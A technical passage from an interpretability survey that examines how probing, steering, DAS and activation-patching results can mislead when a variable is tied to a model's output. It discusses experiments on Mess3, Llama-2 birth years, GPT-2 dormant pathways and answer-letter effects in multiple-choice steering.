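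In the worked example with an exact linear tie, all three terms are zero and the probe predicts the effect perfectly. Guo and colleagues found very different results in four language models on tasks such as recalling capitals, doing simple arithmetic and completing patterns.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the predicted change | Stein residual as a share | Omitted-variable term as a share | Correct sign for deletions: gradient | Correct sign for deletions: probe |
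|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 61% | 51% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 92% | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 73% | 46% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 58% | 41% | 97% | 35% |

The first three columns of figures give median absolute values for a unit push along features chosen by a statistical selection procedure. The last two show how often each method correctly predicted the direction of change when Guo and colleagues deleted a single feature and the output changed. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, which lowered the probes' scores because they read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens.

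These results limit the argument from ties. Even with an exact tie to the output, the effect was only a few percent of what the correlation predicted. The equation w = au did not apply, partly because each probe read a single direction and left out everything that varied with it. Guo and colleagues also analysed the prompts in groups of at most eleven, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix over thousands of dimensions. A large effect from a narrow probe is therefore informative, since the correlation does not guarantee it.

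Guo and colleagues also prove that observed activations and outputs alone do not determine the effect of steering. If two prompts have activations x₁ and x₂, and the direction v is at right angles to their difference, then adding t·v·(x − x₁) to the output function leaves both observed outputs unchanged for any number t but changes the slope along v by t. The same data are therefore consistent with any effect of steering along v.

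The gradient removes this uncertainty about the effect. In small steering experiments, the median ratio of the actual change to the change predicted by the gradient was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. But even an accurate gradient describes only how y responds to h, and two networks with the same response can differ in whether they use z. Guo and colleagues accordingly treat whether a feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour as a broader question that attribution does not answer.

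### Why the usual controls pass

Researchers commonly compare a learned direction with random ones of the same length. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the output direction u is typically about 1/√d. For the 5,376-dimensional activations of Gemma-3-27B, this is 0.014, so a random push has roughly 1.4% of the effect of an equally long push along u. A probe direction that matches only the output direction will therefore have a much larger effect than random directions.

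*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a control for a direction that makes models decline to answer. The random directions were almost at right angles to the learned one (cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B), and they produced no clear systematic change as the push grew. The paper concludes that the effect comes from the direction's "specific orientation" rather than the size of the push. This is correct, but the effect would also depend on orientation if the direction only raised the scores of the words used to decline.

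*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) adds a control with a direction orthogonal to the learned one. Its learned direction for whether an answer is correct had an effect of 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and positive pushes, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for the orthogonal one. If the learned direction were exactly the output direction u, an orthogonal push would have zero dot product with u and leave the output unchanged, so the linear tie also predicts this result.

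Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models with more demanding controls. The learned directions did substantially better than random directions of equal length, directions fitted after shuffling the labels, and directions matched for how much they disturbed the model's other predictions. A linear tie would lead to the same outcome. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between z and y, so cov(h, z) is close to zero and the fitted direction is mostly noise. Matching the disturbance makes the pushes comparable in strength, but it does not point the control directions towards the output.

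Raj's scoring method is more informative than the three controls because it rules out one particular output direction, which none of them does. Raj scored the answer that matched the behaviour, whichever letter it had, so a direction that only favoured the letter A could not explain the results.

A linear tie also produces a graded response to the strength of the push. The output changes by αa‖u‖², which is proportional to α and reverses when α does. Suppose y is a logit difference between two answers that starts at 0, and each unit of z adds 2 to it, as in the worked example. The probability of the first answer is then 12% at −1 unit, 50% with no push, 88% at +1 and 98% at +2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model the probability of the target concept always rises with the strength of the push, along an S-shaped curve. They found mostly the same shape in tests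 on real language models. A tie would also produce the smooth response seen in the preference experiments, although that response does rule out random damage, as defenders of the experiments argue.

Patching a single direction gives an even more striking result. If v is the output direction scaled to length 1, copying the component along v from a source activation into a base activation gives

u·h′ = u·h_base + ‖u‖(v·h_source − v·h_base) = u·h_source

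The edited output equals the source's output for every pair of inputs. If z is an exact linear function of y, the hypothesis that y depends on z predicts the same result, so it scores 100%. DAS would find the same direction, because its training error there is zero. Under the mediation argument, a perfect score over all pairs is decisive, but here a network that never computes z achieves one.

Deletion might seem to be a stricter test, since it checks whether the network needs the direction. One researcher on an online forum proposed using it to test probes that monitor models for unsafe behaviour. The proposal distinguishes between detecting a behaviour, steering it and silencing it, which means making it rarer by removing the direction from the activations. In tests on refusal and flattery, deleting a direction that detected and steered a behaviour did not always silence it. In Gemma-2,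 deleting the difference-of-means direction for refusal made refusals 3 percentage points more common. After the researcher removed the largest source of variation within the groups and refitted the direction, deleting it cut refusals by 17 points.

The check is useful for finding directions that a behaviour does not depend on, but an output direction also passes it. In the linear example, removing the component along u makes y zero for every input, while removing a random direction barely changes y. The tied variable would therefore count as used under Elazar and colleagues' comparison with random deletions.

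A direction can pass the steering test and fail the deletion test because the researcher chooses how much steering adds, while deletion removes only the variation already there. If the activations vary by about 0.1 along a direction and the output rises by 1 for each unit along it, steering by 5 units raises the output by 5, but deleting the variation typically changes it by only 0.1. This could be why steering reversed choices in the preference experiments while deletion left nearly all of them unchanged. The deletion result also counts against the simplest version of the tie account, in which the preference probe found the whole output direction at that layer. If it had, deleting that direction should have left the model with little basis for choosing between the tasks.

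## Which direction each fitting method finds

With unlimited data, a least-squares probe for a variable tied to the output should point along the output direction. But when Emneby and colleagues tested such probes on two networks, the probes pointed along directions with almost no effect on the output. Ridge probes with a well-chosen penalty came much closer to a direction that affects the output. The fitting method can therefore determine whether an intervention appears to work, regardless of what the network computes.

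### Two networks with a tied variable

The first network is a small transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained to predict the next symbol of a random process called Mess3 (*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, 2024). Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. It moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and emits a visible symbol at each step. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes its two parameters. The parameter x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and α is the probability that a state emits its own symbol. Here x is 0.05 and α is 0.85, and each state emits each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

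An observer who sees only the symbols can work out how probable each hidden state is. These three probabilities form the belief state, b, and they determine the best prediction of the next symbol:

P(next symbol = k) = Σ_i Σ_j b_i T_ij E_jk

T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and E_jk is the probability that state j emits symbol k. With the numbers above, the sum simplifies to

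P(next symbol = k) = 0.114 + 0.659·b_k

Each coordinate of the belief state is therefore a linear function of one next-symbol probability. If the network predicts perfectly, the linear tie between belief and output is exact. (It would fail for RRXOR, another process in the same study, in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction.)

Shai and colleagues found that a linear map recovers the belief state from the activations almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues tested whether editing the activations along the probe's directions changes the network's predictions. They used all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, each weighted by its probability, so their data contained no sampling noise. They took the activation at the final normalisation, made the smallest edit that moves the probe's reading to a new belief, and compared the network's new prediction with the prediction implied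 by that belief.

The second network was Llama-2-7B, which received 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". The next token is then the decade digit, and the output is the expected decade:

y = Σ_d d·P(d)

For each direction, they copied the component along it from one person's layer 8 activation into another's, at the last token of the name. A successful edit should move y to the source person's decade.

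In both experiments, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the edited output and its target. For ridge, Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. DAS learned its directions from the results of the patch.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
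|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | OLS | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the variable. Emneby and colleagues scaled birth years to a variance of 1, so the OLS probe accounts for 93% of the variance in the data it was fitted to, the ridge probe for 75%, and a readout along the DAS direction for only 31%. The ranking reverses for interventions. With no edit, Llama-2-7B has an intervention loss of 13.7, or a typical error of 3.7 decades. Ridge reduces this error to 2.7 decades and DAS to 2.5, so even the best direction gives only partial control over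 the answer.

### Why OLS finds directions with no effect

Emneby and colleagues trace the failure to the weight that a probe gives each principal component of the activations. Principal components are orthogonal directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, so the fitting problem splits into a separate problem for each one. The solution is

weight = cov / (variance + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the target and the activation's coordinate along the component, variance is the variance of that coordinate, and n is the number of examples.

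Suppose n is 8,000 and the target has variance 1, as in the birth-year data. One component has variance 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year, so OLS (λ = 0) gives it a weight of 0.25. Another has variance 0.0001 and no real relation to birth year. In a sample of this size, chance typically produces a covariance of about 0.0001 between that component and birth year. Dividing by the variance gives a weight of about 1.1, more than four times that of the informative component.

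With λ = 10,000, ridge adds 1.25 to both variances. The informative component's weight falls slightly, to 0.19, while the meaningless component's weight falls to about 0.0001. In the real data, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, so OLS could put weight on many components like the meaningless one.

The ridge probe's direction depends on how each principal component relates to the target, not just on how much the component varies. Even with a very large λ, a component unrelated to the target gets no weight, whatever its variance. In Llama-2-7B, the largest principal component had a variance of 25,570, but the selected ridge direction put little weight on it.

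Testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama-2-7B. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the prompts, the OLS loss rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On Mess3, the same test would have led to choosing the wrong probe. OLS still predicted held-out beliefs about ten times better than ridge, but editing along its directions did almost nothing.

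Chance covariance cannot explain the Mess3 result, because the main experiment used every sequence. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. The derivation of w = au assumes that activations vary at least a little in every direction, but a variance this small is effectively zero. The normalisation step may be responsible for the small variance, because it subtracts the average of the activation's entries, leaving only rounding error along one direction. Emneby and colleagues do not settle where the covariance along such directions comes from.

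The edits along the OLS direction are also small. In Llama-2-7B, activations vary so little along this direction that copying a component along it typically changes the activation about 13 times less than copying one along the ridge direction. On Mess3, the OLS weights are so large that a tiny edit changes the probe's reading. The experiments therefore show that natural variation along the OLS direction has no effect, but steering along it by a fixed length could still change the output.

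### How the choice of probe affects the conclusion

An OLS probe may give a null result because it missed a direction that affects the output. Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions that change the birth years Llama 2 states, so Emneby and colleagues knew that their probe had missed something. Without that earlier result, a researcher might have concluded that birth year plays no part in the model's answer.

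Choosing the ridge penalty by its intervention loss reduces this risk, but the procedure selects the direction that moves the output most accurately, so its success is not independent evidence that the network uses the variable. In the linear case, when the variable is tied exactly to the output, every ridge direction moves the output the right way, and the procedure would find an effective direction even in a network that never computes the variable.

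Emneby and colleagues point out that selection can only choose among directions that have already been fitted. Each ridge probe was fitted without any intervention, yet the chosen ones lie within 29° of the DAS direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the ridge probes clearly found something that matters for the output. But a ridge probe can find such a direction just because its target is tied to the output.

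The Mess3 edit is made after the final normalisation, where only the unembedding and the softmax remain. No later computation could use the belief state as a belief, so the edit can only work by changing the logits. The low intervention loss shows that the ridge directions control the prediction, but they would also do so if the network represented only predictions. In Llama-2-7B, more than twenty layers follow the edit, and some of them could use a birth year, but the experiment measures only the decade the model outputs.

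### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Classifiers also show a gap between predicting a variable and moving the output. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes in two models, each separating two groups of activations that the paper calls recovering and failed states. The median cosine between a probe's weight vector w and its activation pattern Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B (about 73°) and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77°). The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99.

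The weight vectors also depended more on the training data than the difference of means did. Each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions, and the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Two researchers who fit probes to slightly different data could therefore steer along noticeably different directions.

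Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions in their family, which runs from a discriminant probe to the difference of means. They measured how well each direction detects truthfulness or positive sentiment and how far steering along it changes the model's behaviour. Stronger steering tends to have a larger effect on everything, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

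In all three models and for both concepts, detection was best when the penalty λ was close to the average variance per dimension within the groups. Steering was best at a penalty 10 to 316 times that average, which brings the fitted direction closer to the difference of means. In a wider sweep, the best penalty for steering was larger than the best penalty for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

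The gap varied by concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference between true and false answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. This advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for fitting and steering.

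In the linear case with an exact tie, the OLS probe would be the best direction for a push of a given length. Sadeghi and Becker's results differ partly because their labels came from datasets rather than from the models' own outputs, and partly because they matched pushes by disturbance rather than length. A probe can also improve its predictions by using variation that has little influence on behaviour, as OLS did in the birth-year experiment.

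The difference of means avoids this problem in the linear case, because adding it always changes the output by the gap between the groups' average outputs. This makes it reliable for steering, but the change in output is poor evidence that the network uses the variable that defines the groups.

### Patching the whole state as a reference

Emneby and colleagues used DAS as their standard for an effective direction. But a direction learned by DAS can change the output more than copying the entire activation (whole-state patching) does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigated the source of this excess in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They used whole-state patching as their reference because it involves no training.

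Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, u the gradient of the output, and d a direction of length 1. If curvature is negligible, the effects of the two patches are

copying the component along d: (u·d)(d·Δ)

copying the whole state: u·Δ

If the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are orthogonal and span the whole space, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

Σ_i (u·d_i)(d_i·Δ) = u·Δ

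Copying one component of the state can change the output more than copying the whole state only if copying the remaining components together moves the output the other way. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1), so that copying the whole state changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between Δ and u is about (0.92, 0.38). Copying the component along this direction changes the output by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207.

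The extra 0.207 comes from the patch changing the second coordinate, not from isolating the variable better. The source and base have the same second coordinate, so copying the whole state leaves it unchanged. The patch along (0.92, 0.38) raises it by 0.354, which changes the output.

The largest possible excess depends on the angle θ between u and Δ:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

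At 45°, the ratio is 1.207, as in the example. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the final activation, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. The angle predicted the largest effect they could find with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model.

They then trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models. Patching the whole final activation at the last token reproduces the source run's output exactly, so its effect equals the total effect of switching the input. Their search had found a direction that could exceed this total effect in 1,124 cases. DAS trained with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards a higher probability for the source's answer, exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

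Changing the training objective removed nearly all of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the network, inputs and initial directions the same but trained DAS to minimise the squared difference between its effect and the total effect. Its effect was then a median of 3.0% away from the total effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also checked whether a second feature, opposing the one of interest, could be reducing the effect of the whole state. Some benchmark sentences changed both the noun and its grammatical number. With only the number changed, the DAS effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

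The same pattern appeared in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one region of the sentence at one layer. In one example, the input to Qwen2.5-0.5B was a movie review containing "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced about 10% of the total effect, while DAS produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention patterns as they were in the unedited run, the DAS effect fell to 9%. Most of the excess had come from making later positions attend more to the verb.

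At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with another region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but a researcher who used only DAS could take them as evidence that the network uses those sites.

A squared-error objective does not by itself stop DAS from finding a direction with a larger effect than patching the whole state. Inside the network, squared-error DAS trained to match the total effect exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy DAS. Its effect came close to the whole-state effect only when Tanyel and Ayvaz used the whole-state effect at that site as the target. Emneby and colleagues trained their DAS direction towards the source person's decade, so that direction may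 also do more than the activation at layer 8 normally does.

The reference also changes how to interpret some published scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical information, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the gap to DAS producing effects that patching the whole state does not, rather than to DAS finding better sites.

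Whole-state patching measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, but it does not identify the variable responsible. A patch along the output direction u, scaled to length 1, has an effect of exactly u·Δ, so it shows no excess over the whole-state patch. A patch along Δ has the same effect. In the birth-year example, copying a whole activation transfers the birth year, the upcoming answer and everything else about the source person. If patching along a single direction matched the effect of copying the whole activation, that direction could represent either the birth year or the answer.

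### The dormant-pathway dispute

An earlier argument against learned directions concerns a different problem, in which a patch has the expected effect but uses a route that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden entries:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

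The output does not depend on h₁, so this entry is disconnected. The entry h₂ is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Copying h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5:

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

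y = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The direction v does not involve h₃. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the edit, and the change in h₂ produces the effect. The edit works for every pair of inputs, so a researcher who scores the direction by its results would give it 100%. Whole-state patching also gives 5, so the size of the effect does not look unusual here.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. They used DAS to find a direction in the eighth layer's MLP for the order of the two names. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Its 3,072 hidden entries feed into an output of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on that output.

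| What was patched | Fall in the logit difference, MLP | Fall in the logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the rest of the network ignores, and copying the whole activation slightly helped the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, and further checks supported the direction. (For the residual stream, they defined the disconnected part as whatever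 three attention heads important for this task ignore.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that such effects are "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and that the test for the disconnected part can reject good explanations. Their example is (0, 0, 1) in the copying network, a direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. Removing the part that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

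This objection depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) rescaled to length 1 is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1.6, 0.8) = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

y = 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5

The full effect returns. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same rescaled vector, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Both directions therefore pass the test in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between them is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction take the place of the faithful one. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix MLP entries with residual stream entries.

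Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that the percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a network often contribute to one decision, so a part that consistently shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it seldom reverses the answer alone.

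Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction to replace one answer, such as Paris, with another, such as Rome. They object that this only confirms the trivial hypothesis that the patched network returns the source's answer. The same objection applies to tied variables, as in the birth-year experiment, where the target of the patch is the source person's decade. Testing on new people rules out a direction that works only for the people it was trained on, but it doesn't rule out one that transfers answers without involving a birth year.

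### Activations the network would not normally produce

Interventions can create activations unlike any that occur on real inputs, and the dormant pathway is one case of this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that even patching with natural values can do this. For example, if all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that edited activations differed from natural ones in replications of work with the difference of means, sparse autoencoders and a variant of DAS.

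Such a difference is not always a problem. If it lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore, it cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues consider it harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, and they give an example with the difference of means. In their small network, one unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is silent on every natural input of both classes, A and B. Adding the difference between the class means to one class B activation gives

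(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

The unit now outputs 0.5, which is enough to change the network's decision to A, while the units that normally signal A stay inactive. For the other class B input, the same edit changes the decision through one of those normal units, so the output alone does not show which kind of unit caused the change.

Strong steering makes such problems more likely. Two selected tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) required steering vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activation.

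Grant and colleagues try to keep edited activations closer to natural ones by adding a term to the DAS objective. The term pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small pull made the edited activations more natural without lowering the success rate. They caution that the added term reduces the risk of hidden pathways but cannot rule them out.

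Another approach is to steer along a curved path instead of a straight one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a surface to the natural activations and steers along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared straight and curved steering on a model that infers a probability distribution from numbers in its prompt. Straight steering tended to produce predictions that matched none of the intended distributions, while curved steering kept them much closer to the target.

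Keeping edited activations close to natural ones makes it less likely that the effect comes from a pathway the network does not normally use, but it does not separate a variable from an output to which it is linearly tied. Natural activations for people born later also lead to later answers, so an edit that stays natural still changes the birth year and the answer together.

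## Changing the answer format to see what the effect follows

To separate a variable from the output it is tied to, a researcher needs inputs that pair the two in different ways. Multiple-choice questions can provide them because the prompt defines what each letter means. "C" can mean "expected" in one prompt and "normal" in the next, with no change to the network.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a test called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. The test fits a direction under one assignment of letters, freezes it, and reassigns the letters. Steering along that direction should now favour a different letter if the effect depends on meaning, and the same letter as before if it depends on the letter itself.

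### A worked example

Suppose a prompt describes a behaviour in its setting and asks whether it is taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. While the researcher fits the direction, A always means taboo, B normal and C expected. To get the direction from taboo to expected, the researcher subtracts the mean activation for taboo cases from the mean for expected cases, both taken at the last token before the answer. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named this kind of steering contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

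In these prompts a model that judges a case to be expected is also about to say "C". The difference of means could reflect either fact. The researcher now lets A mean expected, B taboo and C normal, and adds the same direction. Let Δs be the change in a letter's log-likelihood. If the push changes log-likelihoods by 2 units, the two accounts predict:

| | Δs(A) | Δs(B) | Δs(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
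| Meaning of the letter now | expected | taboo | normal |
| Push favours C over A | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Push favours "expected" over "taboo" | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues compute two differences from such changes. The target is the label the direction should favour (here "expected"), and the source is the label it should disfavour ("taboo").

extraction-index effect = Δs(target's original letter) − Δs(source's original letter) = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

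semantic-label effect = Δs(target's current letter) − Δs(source's current letter) = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

If the push favours letters, the extraction-index effect is 4 and the semantic-label effect is −2. If it favours meanings, the values are reversed. Under the original letters, both effects equal 4 either way, so an ordinary steering experiment cannot show whether the push favours letters or meanings.

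### Results on social norms

Gao and colleagues ran the test on NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour in the same setting changes its label when one detail changes. In instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they fitted directions for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected), using up to 2,048 pairs of cases for each. They added each direction about three quarters of the way through the network and tested it on up to 512 new pairs, none of which shared a combination of setting and behaviour with the training data.

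The table shows averages over models and contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length. T, N and E stand for taboo, normal and expected, and the 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Meaning of A/B/C | Semantic-label effect | Extraction-index effect | Extraction-index minus semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/N/E (original) | 4.63 [4.59, 4.67] | 4.63 [4.59, 4.67] | 0 |
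| E/T/N | −0.33 [−0.38, −0.28] | 3.00 [2.98, 3.03] | 3.33 [3.28, 3.38] |
| N/E/T | −0.97 [−1.02, −0.92] | 3.07 [3.04, 3.10] | 4.04 [3.99, 4.10] |
| N/T/E | 0.56 [0.53, 0.59] | 3.56 [3.53, 3.59] | 3.00 [2.96, 3.05] |
| T/E/N | 2.18 [2.14, 2.22] | 4.13 [4.09, 4.17] | 1.95 [1.91, 1.98] |
| E/N/T | 0.02 [−0.01, 0.05] | 3.19 [3.16, 3.22] | 3.17 [3.12, 3.22] |

Most of the push followed the original letters under every reassignment. Even a push that moved only letters would produce some semantic-label effects, because letters and meanings partly overlap. Such a push might raise the target's letter, lower the source's letter by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. The semantic-label effect, averaged over the three contrasts, should then be minus half the extraction-index effect when all three letters change meaning, and zero when only two swap. All but one of the measured values are clearly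 above these predictions, so part of the push seems to follow meaning. If the letter and meaning effects are additive, the five reassignments imply averages of about 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning, which together match the 4.63 measured under the original letters.

In these prompts each letter also kept its row, so "C" could not be distinguished from "the third option". Gao and colleagues therefore crossed all six assignments of meaning with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, which makes 108 conditions. They matched the sets by order, so C corresponds to Z and to 3. For example, let X mean expected, Y taboo and Z normal, and list the options in the order Z, X, Y. For the direction from taboo to expected, the three comparisons are now all different:

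meaning: Δs(X) − Δs(Y)

identifier: Δs(Z) − Δs(X)

row: Δs(Y) − Δs(Z)

| Model | Meaning | Identifier | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.200 | 1.546 | 1.224 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.078 | 0.560 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.345 | 2.016 | 0.158 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.531 | 1.353 | 0.093 |

The identifier mattered more than the row in all four models, and more than the meaning in all but Qwen. These results exclude the 10 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and identifiers in which the model failed a short quiz on what the identifiers meant.

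Confusion about the new letters does not explain the result. Without steering, the models averaged only 47 to 51% correct, where guessing gives 33%. But on the 309 pairs that a model answered correctly under all six letter assignments, the average identifier effect was 1.455, which was 0.426 larger than the meaning effect.

The effect was much weaker with unfamiliar identifiers. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so much of the direction's effect was specific to the letters used to fit it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports a pattern that might explain the rest. When options were labelled with letters such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models studied first assigned probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the displayed letters only in late layers. A push towards C before such a switch could partly become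 a push towards Z. Gao and colleagues warn against concluding that the models represent an abstract index.

### Where the letter effect arises

Gao and colleagues repeated the A/B/C test at four depths, giving each direction the same length at every depth. They measured these effects as differences in probability, so the numbers can't be compared with those above.

| Depth | Effect under original letters | Extraction-index effect | Extraction-index minus semantic-label effect |
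|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the network, the push followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. This then reversed, and at the two deepest layers the push followed the letter more in all four models. A researcher who looked only at the effect under the original letters would have picked the layer 75% of the way through the network, where the preference for the letter was strongest.

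The position where the direction was fitted mattered even more. When Gao and colleagues fitted it on activations from the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the extraction-index effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Lengthening the new direction to match the old one did not restore the effect, nor did adding the new direction at the position where it was fitted. The semantic-label effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007. The new direction barely changed the answer, so it was not a cleaner control for social norms. The network may still encode the norm at that point in a form that adding this direction does not affect.

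Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a sequence that fits these results. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which of four options the model would choose, then permuted the letters without retraining the probes. Right after the last option, middle-layer probes tracked the position of the chosen content and failed to predict its new letter. Just before the answer, late-layer probes predicted the new letter and no longer tracked the content. Patching along the probe's directions restored the original answer only at the final token. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, report a similar separation for medical questions. Three medical features that were active while two models processed a patient's case were inactive in all 60 cases at the token where each model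 picked its answer letter.

A direction fitted at the last token before the answer is likely to encode the answer letter, even if the model chose based on the content of the options. Gilg and colleagues avoided this particular problem in their preference experiments on Gemma-3-27B by fitting their probe on prompts that offered no choice.

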